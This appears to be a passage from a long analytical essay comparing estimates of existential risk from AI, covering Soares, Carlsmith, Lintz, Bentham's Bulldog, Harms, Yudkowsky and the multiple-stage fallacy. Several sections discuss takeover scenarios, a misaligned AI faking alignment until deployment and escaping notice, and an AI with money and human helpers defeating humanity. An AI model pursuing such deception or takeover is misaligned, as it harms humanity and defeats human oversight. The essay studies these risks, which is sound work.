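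This is nearly right. In the example, a competent world still has a 5 percent chance of failing at each requirement, so a long enough list would make it likely to fail too. Soares's floor holds if a competent world would deal with almost anything.

The concession makes his estimate depend on how likely the world is to be competent. Suppose an incompetent world has only an even chance of meeting each of the six requirements, so that it survives less than 2 percent of the time. For ruin to be more than 90 percent likely, the chance that the world is competent must then be below about 12 percent. If the incompetent world keeps its 64 percent chance at each requirement, the limit is about 5 percent. Someone who accepted all six requirements but gave competence a 30 percent chance would put ruin at about 77 percent, assuming even chances for the incompetent world.

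The only thing Soares knows of that could undermine his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He thinks this is unlikely, citing the American response to COVID and the small share of AI researchers who work on what he regards as the lethal problems. He also suspects that many people are hopeful only about the parts of the problem they know least. Technical people can see that alignment research is going badly but imagine that policy people have things under control, while policy people see the trouble in policy and imagine that the technical work is going well.

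He leaves a few other ways to survive. His whole model might be wrong. Humanity might meet all the requirements despite its incompetence, though he gives this a "teeny" chance. People might also avoid the problem for a while by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. These chances, together with the chance that he is wrong about competence, must total less than 10 percent.

### Requirements that can replace one another

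The chance of survival is also higher if success on some requirements can make up for failure on others. Soares notes that a good enough technical solution might compensate for badly run teams or poor coordination between countries, but he does not say how much this should change the estimate.

Alex Lintz, who discussed the model with Soares, developed it in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022). He reduced the list to three things: technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between those able to deploy AGI. In his version, humanity needs a total of 100 points from the three pillars. It could get 33, 33 and 34, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. It needs some points from every pillar, because even a cheap and easy alignment method is useless if the leading companies do not adopt it. Progress on one pillar can also make another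 easier. If researchers could reliably tell what an AGI was thinking, company leaders would find it much easier to decide whether to deploy it.

The earlier invented example shows how much substitution could matter. The table gives the chance of survival if humanity must meet all six requirements, any five, or any four.

| Requirements that must hold | Independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
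| All six | 12% | 20% |
| Any five | 42% | 43% |
| Any four | 74% | 70% |

If humanity can miss just one requirement, its chance of survival rises from 12 percent to 42 percent, a much bigger change than the one from correlation. Correlation helps when every requirement must be met, because successes are more likely to occur together, but it hurts when humanity can miss several, because too many are then more likely to fail at once.

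Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe an extreme case in which there are ten safety techniques, each sufficient on its own and each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10 percent. They compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses. Correlation should therefore worry optimists who rely on several kinds of protection, even though it helps their case against Soares's list.

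Some of Soares's fifteen requirements look replaceable. Leaks matter mostly because they shorten a company's lead, so a company with a quick and cheap alignment method could survive them. It is harder to think of a substitute for being able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Humanity probably needs considerably fewer than fifteen of these things to go right, but it does need some of them.

Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of control and distribution. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies would keep them away from terrorists but concentrate power. Spreading the technology widely would avoid concentrating power but make it easier for terrorists to get. If two requirements each have a 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting both is 49 percent when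 they are independent, and can fall as low as 40 percent when meeting one makes the other less likely.

The disagreement is deeper if any one of several routes would be enough for survival. Cappelen and colleagues describe four. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, the systems might have goals that lead them to leave people alone, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the routes' chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. If every route has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6 percent. If every route has a 10 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. For an estimate above 90 percent, the routes' average chance of working has to be below about 2.6 percent.

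Soares's list is compatible with this view, because most of it covers what the alignment route requires. Someone could agree with him that this route has a 10 percent chance of success, give a lasting ban a 20 percent chance if alignment fails, and so put the chance of ruin at 72 percent. The government halt that MIRI calls for in *The problem* would make most of Soares's requirements unnecessary for as long as it lasted.

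A halt depends on the same governments whose competence Soares doubts, so it is not an independent chance of survival. A halt might also end badly. In one of Lintz's scenarios, the US government shuts down every rival project and holds off deploying its own AGI for a decade. The public grows impatient, the head of the project declares the AGI probably safe, and it kills everyone.

### One decisive deployment

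Soares's first group of requirements describes one organization building an aligned AGI and using it to prevent the world's destruction. People in this debate call such a use a pivotal act. Christiano thinks the idea is misguided because aligned AI systems could make the world safer through a lot of ordinary work. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous a misaligned system would be, and take up opportunities that such a system might otherwise use to grow explosively.

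If Christiano is right, humanity may not need one organization with a lead of several years, or a single plan for saving the world. He agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system could take over if it wanted to. But he thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before then. Weaker AIs could also help people solve alignment in time or delay that point, though not forever.

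Lintz later said that his thinking had moved somewhat in this direction. The change makes the odds of survival harder to calculate, because what humanity must do, and by when, now depends on what happens along the way. It does not necessarily make survival more likely, since weaker AIs could also do damage that leaves people less able to respond. A reader of Soares's essay complained that he had left out warning shots, serious but survivable accidents that might lead to a huge effort at prevention. Soares had mentioned them, but only to dismiss the hope of such a response as wishful thinking.

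### The premise that the AI would win

The list also leaves out a premise pessimists need, which is that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. In a comment on Soares's essay, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal complained that Soares had assumed a nearly 100 percent chance that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. He added that an AI might do things people do not want without causing extinction.

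Economists have written the premise into a formula. Slightly rearranged, the one in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Here p₁ is the chance that AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that people cannot correct it even if it is well aligned. Doom can't be more likely than takeover, so if p₂ is 80 percent, p(doom) is at most 80 percent, however badly alignment goes.

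Bensinger answered titotal a week later. He argued that evolution did not select human brains for science, so minds much better at it are probably possible. He noted that the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. He called this a strong hint, though not proof, that people are similarly bad at physical science. In a later piece for MIRI, he argued that an AI has many possible advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of several would be enough to outperform them.

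The wider case also includes this premise. Soares says he mostly agrees with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with any reasonable connection to the world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that persuades or bribes somebody to help it build tiny molecular machines.

These replies make a good case that AI could become much better than people at many kinds of thinking, but they are weaker evidence that it would win a conflict. AlphaGo Zero knew the exact rules of Go and could practise repeatedly, whereas an AI could not practise taking over the world. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal argues that any takeover plan would include steps the AI could not work out by calculation alone. It would have to experiment, which would take time and might expose it. One commenter replied that companies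 will want AIs that can plan strategically, get people to do things, control machinery and run large organizations, which are many of the skills a takeover would need.

How much the pessimists' argument depends on this premise varies with the kind of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in scattered places under very different conditions. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why nobody intervenes in time and why no group of survivors adapts, so the pessimists' own case requires several things to happen. Permanent disempowerment does not have to begin with a disaster. People might hand over one important decision after another to AI until they cannot realistically take them back.

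A pessimist can also argue that only one rogue AI has to succeed. If each had an even chance and people kept building more, the chance that one of the first four succeeded would be about 94 percent. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures, whereas titotal expects each one to bring closer monitoring and more money for safety. If each failure instead halved the next AI's chance, the chance that any of them succeeded would never pass about 71 percent, however many attempts followed.

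## How others reach lower estimates

Someone can agree that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and still put the chance of doom at 5 percent. People who do this usually see several points at which events could go well, give each a fair chance of success, and multiply the probabilities of failure. Joe Carlsmith did this in the 2021 report that Lifland reviewed, as did the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares and Harms replied that this method gives estimates that are too low.

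### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems outside human control will have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity by 2070. The estimate excludes people misusing AI and catastrophes in which no AI seeks power. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

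He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because they need not be better than people at nearly everything.

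Here are his premises, slightly shortened. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
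4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be: 95 percent.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

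The two premises with the lowest probabilities lower the estimate most. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a useful AI that never sought power under any circumstances. But the third premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and developers can limit both what it can do and where they use it. He finds it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would remove much of it. An AI might pretend to be aligned until it was deployed, but it would have to care about being deployed, have enough to gain from it, and escape notice while people were looking for this kind of deception. Companies that released a suspect system would also risk lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves.

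On the fifth premise, disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas. A world could suffer that much and still recover, especially if AI improves slowly enough for people to respond. But he gives disempowerment a 40 percent chance because a world that had already let AI do such damage would be in serious trouble.

None of these answers is extreme. Someone who gave all six premises 90 percent would end up at 53 percent, and to reach 90 percent they would need to average about 98 percent per premise. Carlsmith's low estimate also doesn't depend much on slow progress in AI. If APS systems were certain to be possible by 2070, his other five numbers would still give only about 8 percent.

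He has little trust in the result. When he tried high and low values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also had doubts that the premises do not capture. The scenario struck him as very specific, and he thinks visions of the future that specific are generally wrong. He worried too that he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about AI, which could have pushed his estimate up.

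### Five chances to escape

The Bulldog's estimate, which Harms quotes and clarifies after talking to him, covers extinction or disempowerment through misaligned AI at any time, even in the very distant future. He lists five ways humanity might avoid it and gives each a chance of working if the ones before it have failed:

1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10 percent.
2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough without any special effort: 70 percent.
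3. Researchers find better alignment methods: 70 percent.
4. An AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down: 60 percent.
5. Even a superintelligence proves unable to defeat humanity: 20 percent.

Doom happens only if all five fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He gives ordinary training such a high chance partly because the AI models built so far strike him as friendly, which Harms disputes. If training fails, he expects researchers to test systems repeatedly, look inside them for signs of scheming, and get help from AI. He expects people to react to a frightening near miss as they did to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He doubts that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, since John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have done it.

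The Bulldog's reasoning does not depend on his optimistic numbers. If each escape had a 90 percent chance of failing, all five would fail 59 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, all five would fail about a third of the time. He calls it insane that the risk is as high as 2.6 percent, and thinks a misaligned superintelligence is much more likely to kill you than a car accident.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

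Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations like these the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, the election forecaster Nate Silver broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave him little chance of getting through them all, but Trump won the nomination.

Harms quotes Yudkowsky on three mistakes people make when they estimate an event's probability by breaking it into stages. They don't change their minds enough as they imagine each stage happening. They forget that the event may happen without some of the stages. And they tend to pick probabilities near the middle, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

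The first mistake is the least obvious, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that the pessimists are right about AI in general. If they are right, each of five bad steps has a 95 percent chance of happening, and if they are wrong, each has a 40 percent chance. The chance of the first step is then

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51

If the first step happens, that is evidence for the pessimists. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right rises to about 37 percent, which raises the chance of the second step to about 60 percent. By the same reasoning, the remaining steps get 72, 82 and 89 percent, and multiplying all five gives about 16 percent. Somebody who imagined each step happening but never updated would wrongly use 51 percent every time and get 3.5 percent.

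The corrected estimate is still only 16 percent, below the 20 percent chance initially given to the pessimists being right. Fixing the multiple-stage fallacy can raise a low estimate a good deal, but it cannot bring someone near 90 percent unless they already find the pessimists' general picture very convincing.

### Soares's charge against Carlsmith

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report but thought 5 percent much too low. He suspected that the number of premises had largely produced it. Somebody who tries to be reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about one half, so with n steps the answer comes out near

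1 / 2ⁿ

If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, for six steps and 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent, for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between the two.

Carlsmith had foreseen part of this objection. In an appendix he cut the argument to three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also restated the argument as a list of reasons why people might be fine. Soares thought the shorter version helped a little but the restated one did not help at all, because catastrophe still needed every premise to hold and survival still needed only one to fail. If each of n separate reasons for survival has an even chance, the chance that at least one works is

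(2ⁿ − 1) / 2ⁿ

which is about 98 percent for six reasons and 87.5 percent for three. Whoever writes the list decides which outcome looks unlikely.

Soares wanted Carlsmith to also list what survival requires. As an example, he supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Somebody trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. The next year, he published a longer list of what must go right, which applies the same idea.

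In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland likewise thought that the way Carlsmith divided up the problem could lead Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards estimates that were too low.

It is hard to tell from Carlsmith's numbers whether he committed the fallacy. If he had been giving middling answers out of habit, his three premises should have multiplied to about 12.5 percent. In fact they averaged 40 percent, and their product stayed close to 5 percent. But Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent, and he was used to thinking in six premises, so the shorter version is not an independent check. He admitted that it did little to remove this kind of bias.

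### Soares's own 77 and 69 percent

Soares estimated his own probabilities for the three-premise version. He gave an 85 percent chance of APS systems by 2070, a 95 percent chance that alignment would be much harder than building a tempting but misaligned system, and a 95 percent chance that such systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give 77 percent. He later made quick estimates for the six-premise version, rounding each to the nearest 5 percent, and got 69 percent.

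| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
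| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.1 |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 13 |

Soares thought both of his totals were too low. When he answered the same question with more steps, his total fell by eight points, which he took as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself. He expected his later numbers to rise if he thought about them longer. He also thought some catastrophes would fail to meet one of Carlsmith's conditions, mostly because somebody might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that did not look attractive to deploy.

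Neither figure reaches 90 percent, and both cover only the years up to 2070. Soares's three-premise version leaves a 23 percent chance of survival, and 15 of those points are the chance that humanity has more time than he expects and nobody can build APS systems by then. He told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds of survival if AGI came after 2070. If APS systems can be built by 2070, his other two numbers imply a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, and his six-premise numbers imply 81 percent.

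His 2021 case was therefore close to near-certain pessimism only if powerful AI came fairly soon. To reach an unconditional figure above 90 percent, like the one he gave in 2022, even someone who was 95 percent sure of ruin once powerful AI arrived would also have to be about 95 percent sure that it would arrive in time.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that people can make an event look unlikely by adding steps, but he thinks arguments differ in how many separate things they require. A prediction that you will win the lottery next New Year's Day and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to judge it. A good breakdown includes only as many steps as the argument needs. If one underlying cause drives several steps, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, it should be its own premise.

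He thought his own subject, AI catastrophe, had at least two separate parts, since AI has to arrive and everyone then has to lose out as a result. He considered three parts close to the minimum. Reasonable people could be unsure of each of the three for unrelated reasons, so he did not think he had added steps just to make catastrophe look unlikely.

He also denied that his premises missed many catastrophes. Almost any story of AI taking over involves huge damage and people losing power, and the main ones also involve strong incentives and hard alignment problems. He doubted that cases outside his premises made up anywhere near half of the risk. If he was right, including them would at most double his 5 percent estimate.

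Soares's example of what survival needs has the same weakness he saw in Carlsmith's report, since it assumes that all three requirements are necessary. Carlsmith pointed out that people might survive even if they had less than 20 years, and that a research community that was not very competent could still solve an easy version of alignment. Each such exception raises the chance of survival above 22.5 percent.

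He traced most of the disagreement to their views on many separate questions. He gave more weight than Soares to the possibilities that alignment is easy, that AI progress is slow or gradual, that people build mostly systems that do not plan, that institutions respond well, and that some crucial part of the discussion is confused. He therefore thought many premises that Soares put above 90 percent had a substantial chance of being false. The table supports this explanation. The two disagree about every premise, and together these differences produce the factor of 13 between their totals. The largest single difference, over whether serious damage would grow into disempowerment, is a factor of only 2.4.

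Carlsmith accepted that his premises might be more closely linked than he had allowed. He was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because people might be more likely than he had assumed to lose control in a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that premise to Soares's 95 percent would have brought his total to about 12 percent. For the other premises, the most likely common cause he could think of was that "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general". He thought the ease of alignment had little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He saw the link between them as mainly a matter of evidence, since learning that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him on the rest.

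### Harms against the 2.6 percent

The Bulldog anticipated the objection that he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply probabilities when an argument needs many things to be true. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who gets through the first three stages will very probably get through the rest, whereas an unaligned AI might still give itself away or fail to defeat humanity.

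Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thought people can say they have assumed the earlier failures without actually doing so. The Bulldog had written that many steps are considerably uncertain if we take "the outside view" on each, judging by general experience instead of the details of the case. Harms replied that nobody can do that deep inside an imagined chain of events. Suppose you asked about humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each year for a century, and 99 percent seemed a sensible answer for a year you knew nothing about. Multiplied together, those answers would imply a 63 percent chance of doom, even though you had learned nothing.

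His best example of a failure to update concerns the two alignment stages. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. Yet the Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage include shaping a system's drives through reinforcement learning, which is largely the method that failed. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91 percent chance of success. This is equivalent to two successive stages with a 70 percent chance of success each, since the chance that both fail is 9 percent. But the single figure makes it much more obvious that the estimate is very confident for an unsolved problem.

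Harms later conceded that the Bulldog may have been using "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name of one training method, as shorthand for today's alignment methods in general. This reading weakens much of what Harms wrote about that method, but it also worsens the overlap between the stages, because if all of today's methods fail, even fewer remain that might work at the third stage.

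For the fourth stage to save humanity, Harms said, an AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step had an 80 percent chance, all five would happen about a third of the time, far below the Bulldog's 60 percent. Harms was deliberately using the Bulldog's own sentence about multiplying 80 percents against him, but his reply has the same weakness as the original, because he got a low chance of a successful shutdown by splitting it into five steps and giving each a fairly modest number. People who had already seen a frightening AI and united against it would be much more likely to ban the technology afterwards.

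Even conceding this point entirely would not change much. With a one in three chance of a shutdown, the Bulldog's total rises from 2.6 percent to about 4.4 percent. His two alignment stages have a much larger effect. If ordinary training had a 30 percent chance of working instead of 70 percent, and later methods also had a 30 percent chance, the total would be about 14 percent with his other estimates unchanged.

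At the last stage, the Bulldog suggested that an AI might need to run experiments where people could see them. Harms asked why being seen would stop the AI, since by then people would already have failed to notice or act on the danger. An AI with money, human helpers and access to laboratories might not need to hide.

Harms also listed dangers that the five stages leave out, such as people gradually giving up power to AI, a single rogue system holding humanity hostage, and people misusing an AI that does what they ask. The Bulldog had separately put misuse at about 8 percent. Adding that to 2.6 percent gives at most 10.6 percent, and less if some futures contain both. Because of this possible overlap, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each kind of catastrophe to get the chance of avoiding them all. *The Economics of p(doom)* partly avoids the problem because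 the two paths to doom that its formula adds cannot overlap.

The two men disagree less about the first stage than it seems. The Bulldog included a global ban among the reasons nobody might build superintelligence, and Harms hopes for one too. Harms thinks expecting safety from a ban should count as agreeing with the book, which itself calls for people to stop until they have better methods. If the Bulldog assumed that somebody did build superintelligence, his estimate would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9 percent. Harms thinks anyone whose estimate is below 5 percent on that assumption is either overconfident or uninformed.

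### What breaking the question up can settle

Harms would replace the Bulldog's list with two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. This removes the double counting, but it combines everything from training to takeover into a single probability, the one the two sides disagree about. Carlsmith warned that short versions of an argument can hide how many separate claims it depends on.

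Estimating the risk both in stages and directly can still show whether someone believes their own numbers. The Bulldog's last four stages imply that superintelligence, once built, would turn out fine 97 percent of the time. If he were asked for that number directly and said 80 percent, he would have to revise one of his estimates, because 80 percent implies an overall risk of 18 percent. A pessimist who puts the overall risk at 95 percent can likewise check whether they would give Carlsmith's six premises an average probability of more than 99 percent and, if not, ask where else the risk comes from.

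Splitting the question also leaves open what happens in futures that meet neither all the conditions listed for catastrophe nor all those listed for survival. Carlsmith's six premises for catastrophe all hold in about 5 percent of futures, and Soares's three example requirements for survival all hold in 22.5 percent. In the remaining futures, nearly three quarters of the total, at least one premise and at least one requirement fail. People survive in all of these futures if Carlsmith's list is complete, and in none of them if the list of example requirements is complete.

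If AI never disempowers humanity, the catastrophe Carlsmith was estimating has not happened, so his fifth premise is necessary by definition. The 20 years of preparation in Soares's example are not necessary in the same way, so Carlsmith's method has the sounder structure. But the 40 percent doesn't follow from that structure. Soares could accept every premise as written, replace the 40 percent with 95 percent, and get a high answer from the same formula.

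The two men's estimates differ by a factor of thirteen. Their disagreement over two premises, whether developers can make AI safe enough in practice and whether people could recover from a disaster, accounts for a factor of about five. Deciding who is right about those premises takes evidence about how training shapes AI systems and how people respond when one goes wrong, which rearranging the steps of the argument can't provide.

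## Why many refuse to put a number on it

Carlsmith, Soares and the Bulldog each gave a probability for every step, so anyone can see where they disagree. Yudkowsky mostly refuses to do this. In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tried to get a figure from him during a long text conversation. They had been discussing miracles, Yudkowsky's word for favourable surprises.

Ngo had assumed that a miracle was something with a negligible chance of happening, but Yudkowsky said that such events are not much use in plans. He wanted people to stay ready for a miracle nobody had thought of, and had called this "our last hope". Ngo asked how likely it was, overall, that a miracle would save us. Yudkowsky said he did not find probabilities especially helpful there, and suspected that he would not publish one if he had it. Ngo then asked whether it was more or less than 10 percent. Yudkowsky answered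 "Less," and said this was largely because humanity seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle.

If miracles are the last hope, his answer implies a p(doom) above 90 percent. His remark about preparation is more informative than the number. An 8 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, for example, could mean a 40 percent chance of a miracle and a 20 percent chance that people are ready to use it, or an 8 percent chance of a miracle that people would certainly use. The best response in the first case is to prepare researchers and companies for a breakthrough, and in the second it is to look for one. Ngo said afterwards that he was much less sure how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that a miracle to him might not be one to Ngo, because something that was impossible under his own model was possible under Ngo's.

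### What one number hides

Yudkowsky later attacked the term p(doom) in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full. He complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that just as they seemed to listen, they began trading p(doom) instead. He also objected that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how things work, and that a useful estimate has to depend on what people do.

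An invented example shows both problems. Ann thinks there is a 95 percent chance of doom if anyone builds superintelligence, and an even chance that governments ban it in time. Ben thinks a ban is nearly hopeless and puts the chance that somebody builds superintelligence at 95 percent, but gives humanity even odds of surviving it. Both have a p(doom) of 47.5 percent, yet Ann should work on the ban and Ben on alignment.

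Harms makes a similar complaint about people who say their p(doom) is low because humanity might stop. Someone who feels relaxed because she expects a ban is relying on other people to be alarmed enough to pass one.

Giving separate numbers for each course of action would help, but people would still have to agree on what counts as doing nothing. A reader of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this baseline is easy to define for asteroids, because nobody causes them, and fairly easy for climate change, because a company has little reason to cut emissions unless forced to. AI companies, however, have to make their systems do what customers want in order to sell them, so they do some work on control anyway.

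Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answers would be informative, since one person might name a treaty enforced by armies and another might say that no policy is needed. But commenters on his thread asked whose policy he meant, and whether preventing extinction meant reducing the chance to 50 percent, 10 percent or 1 percent. One recalled, without being able to find the source, that Yudkowsky had said he would take any solution that reduced the chance of doom to 50 percent or less, which, if correct, means that answering his question also requires estimating a probability.

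### Arguing about the person

Harms writes that he detests the "P(doom)" meme because he would rather discuss ideas than whether somebody has the right probability. When the Bulldog called Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, Harms replied that their book does not ask readers to be more than 90 percent confident of anything. He said it makes a claim about what superintelligence would do, and that this claim is true or false regardless of how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are. He added that the Bulldog knew almost nothing about the experiences that had made them so pessimistic.

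He is right that an overconfident person can still be correct. But most readers cannot check the technical arguments, so they will reasonably treat the authors' confidence as part of the evidence. The book's title also encourages this. The page for a March 2026 podcast with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, said that according to the book our present path will "almost certainly" end the species. Harms himself finds it hard to leave confidence out of the discussion. In the same review he calls the Bulldog's optimism extreme and urges him to move closer to the view of Toby Ord, a more worried philosopher.

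Once someone gives a number, the conversation tends to become about the number. Yudkowsky compares p(doom) to an astrological sign, something people exchange to show what sort of person they are. One commenter on his thread had noticed people with high estimates recommending that everyone ignore those with low ones, and vice versa. Another commenter leaves numbers out of his posts because about half the replies would otherwise be about them. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declines to give interviewers a p(doom). He says he is not particularly confident in his answer, and that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

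Published numbers can also influence later estimates. A researcher who privately puts the probability of catastrophe at 40 percent may announce 20 after reading that most colleagues say 10. Readers may then count the 20 as an independent opinion, although it partly reflects what the colleagues said. This is a good reason to form an estimate before looking at anyone else's, but a weaker reason never to publish one.

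### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky was reluctant to put numbers on such beliefs long before p(doom) came into wide use. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he advised against turning a gut feeling into a percentage without some numerical basis for it. A baseball player who wants to catch a ball does better to trust his eyes than to calculate the probability of each place it might land. Yudkowsky still thought the laws of probability were correct, but often too hard for people to apply.

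Yudkowsky's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. At a conference on global catastrophes, a speaker had argued against switching it on. The speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers declaring it safe contained a mistake, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if they did, the collider would destroy the world. Together, these gave a chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong, but objected to the "air of authority" that the numbers gave to a guess. He thought the speaker would have given the same numbers whatever physicists had published, so no further research could have lowered them. Many of Yudkowsky's own critics now also object to made-up probabilities of doom.

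He admitted that his refusal left him inconsistent. A lottery machine with exactly a one in a million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than the collider did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He chose to live with the inconsistency rather than adjust his numbers, and said he would go on writing "maybe", "probably" and "surely" instead of 40, 70 and 95 percent.

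Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates probabilities like that is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The week Hubinger's estimate spread, Axios explained that people inside an AI company can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside heard it as they would an airline's announcement of a one in ten chance of a crash.

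That explanation works for 10 percent and perhaps for 50, but not for 95, because someone who does not know what will happen has no reason to be nearly sure. A person whose estimate is that high is claiming to know something, and can fairly be asked what it is. Yudkowsky would answer that ruin is the default, so ignorance leads to a high number. The dispute is then about whether ruin is the default, and that claim needs a better defence than a gut feeling.

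### Rejecting the low numbers too

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should ignore all estimates of the risk, high or low. They say a government that restricts what people can do has to justify the restrictions to those who lose out, such as companies that rely on freely available AI models, and it can't do that with a number nobody can explain.

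Some who refuse to give a probability think there are only three ways to justify one to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts, of which they have seen thousands, and using theory to work out how often large ones should come. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

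In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about such risks, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave a figure near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found mostly the kind of speculation anybody might offer about superintelligent machines.

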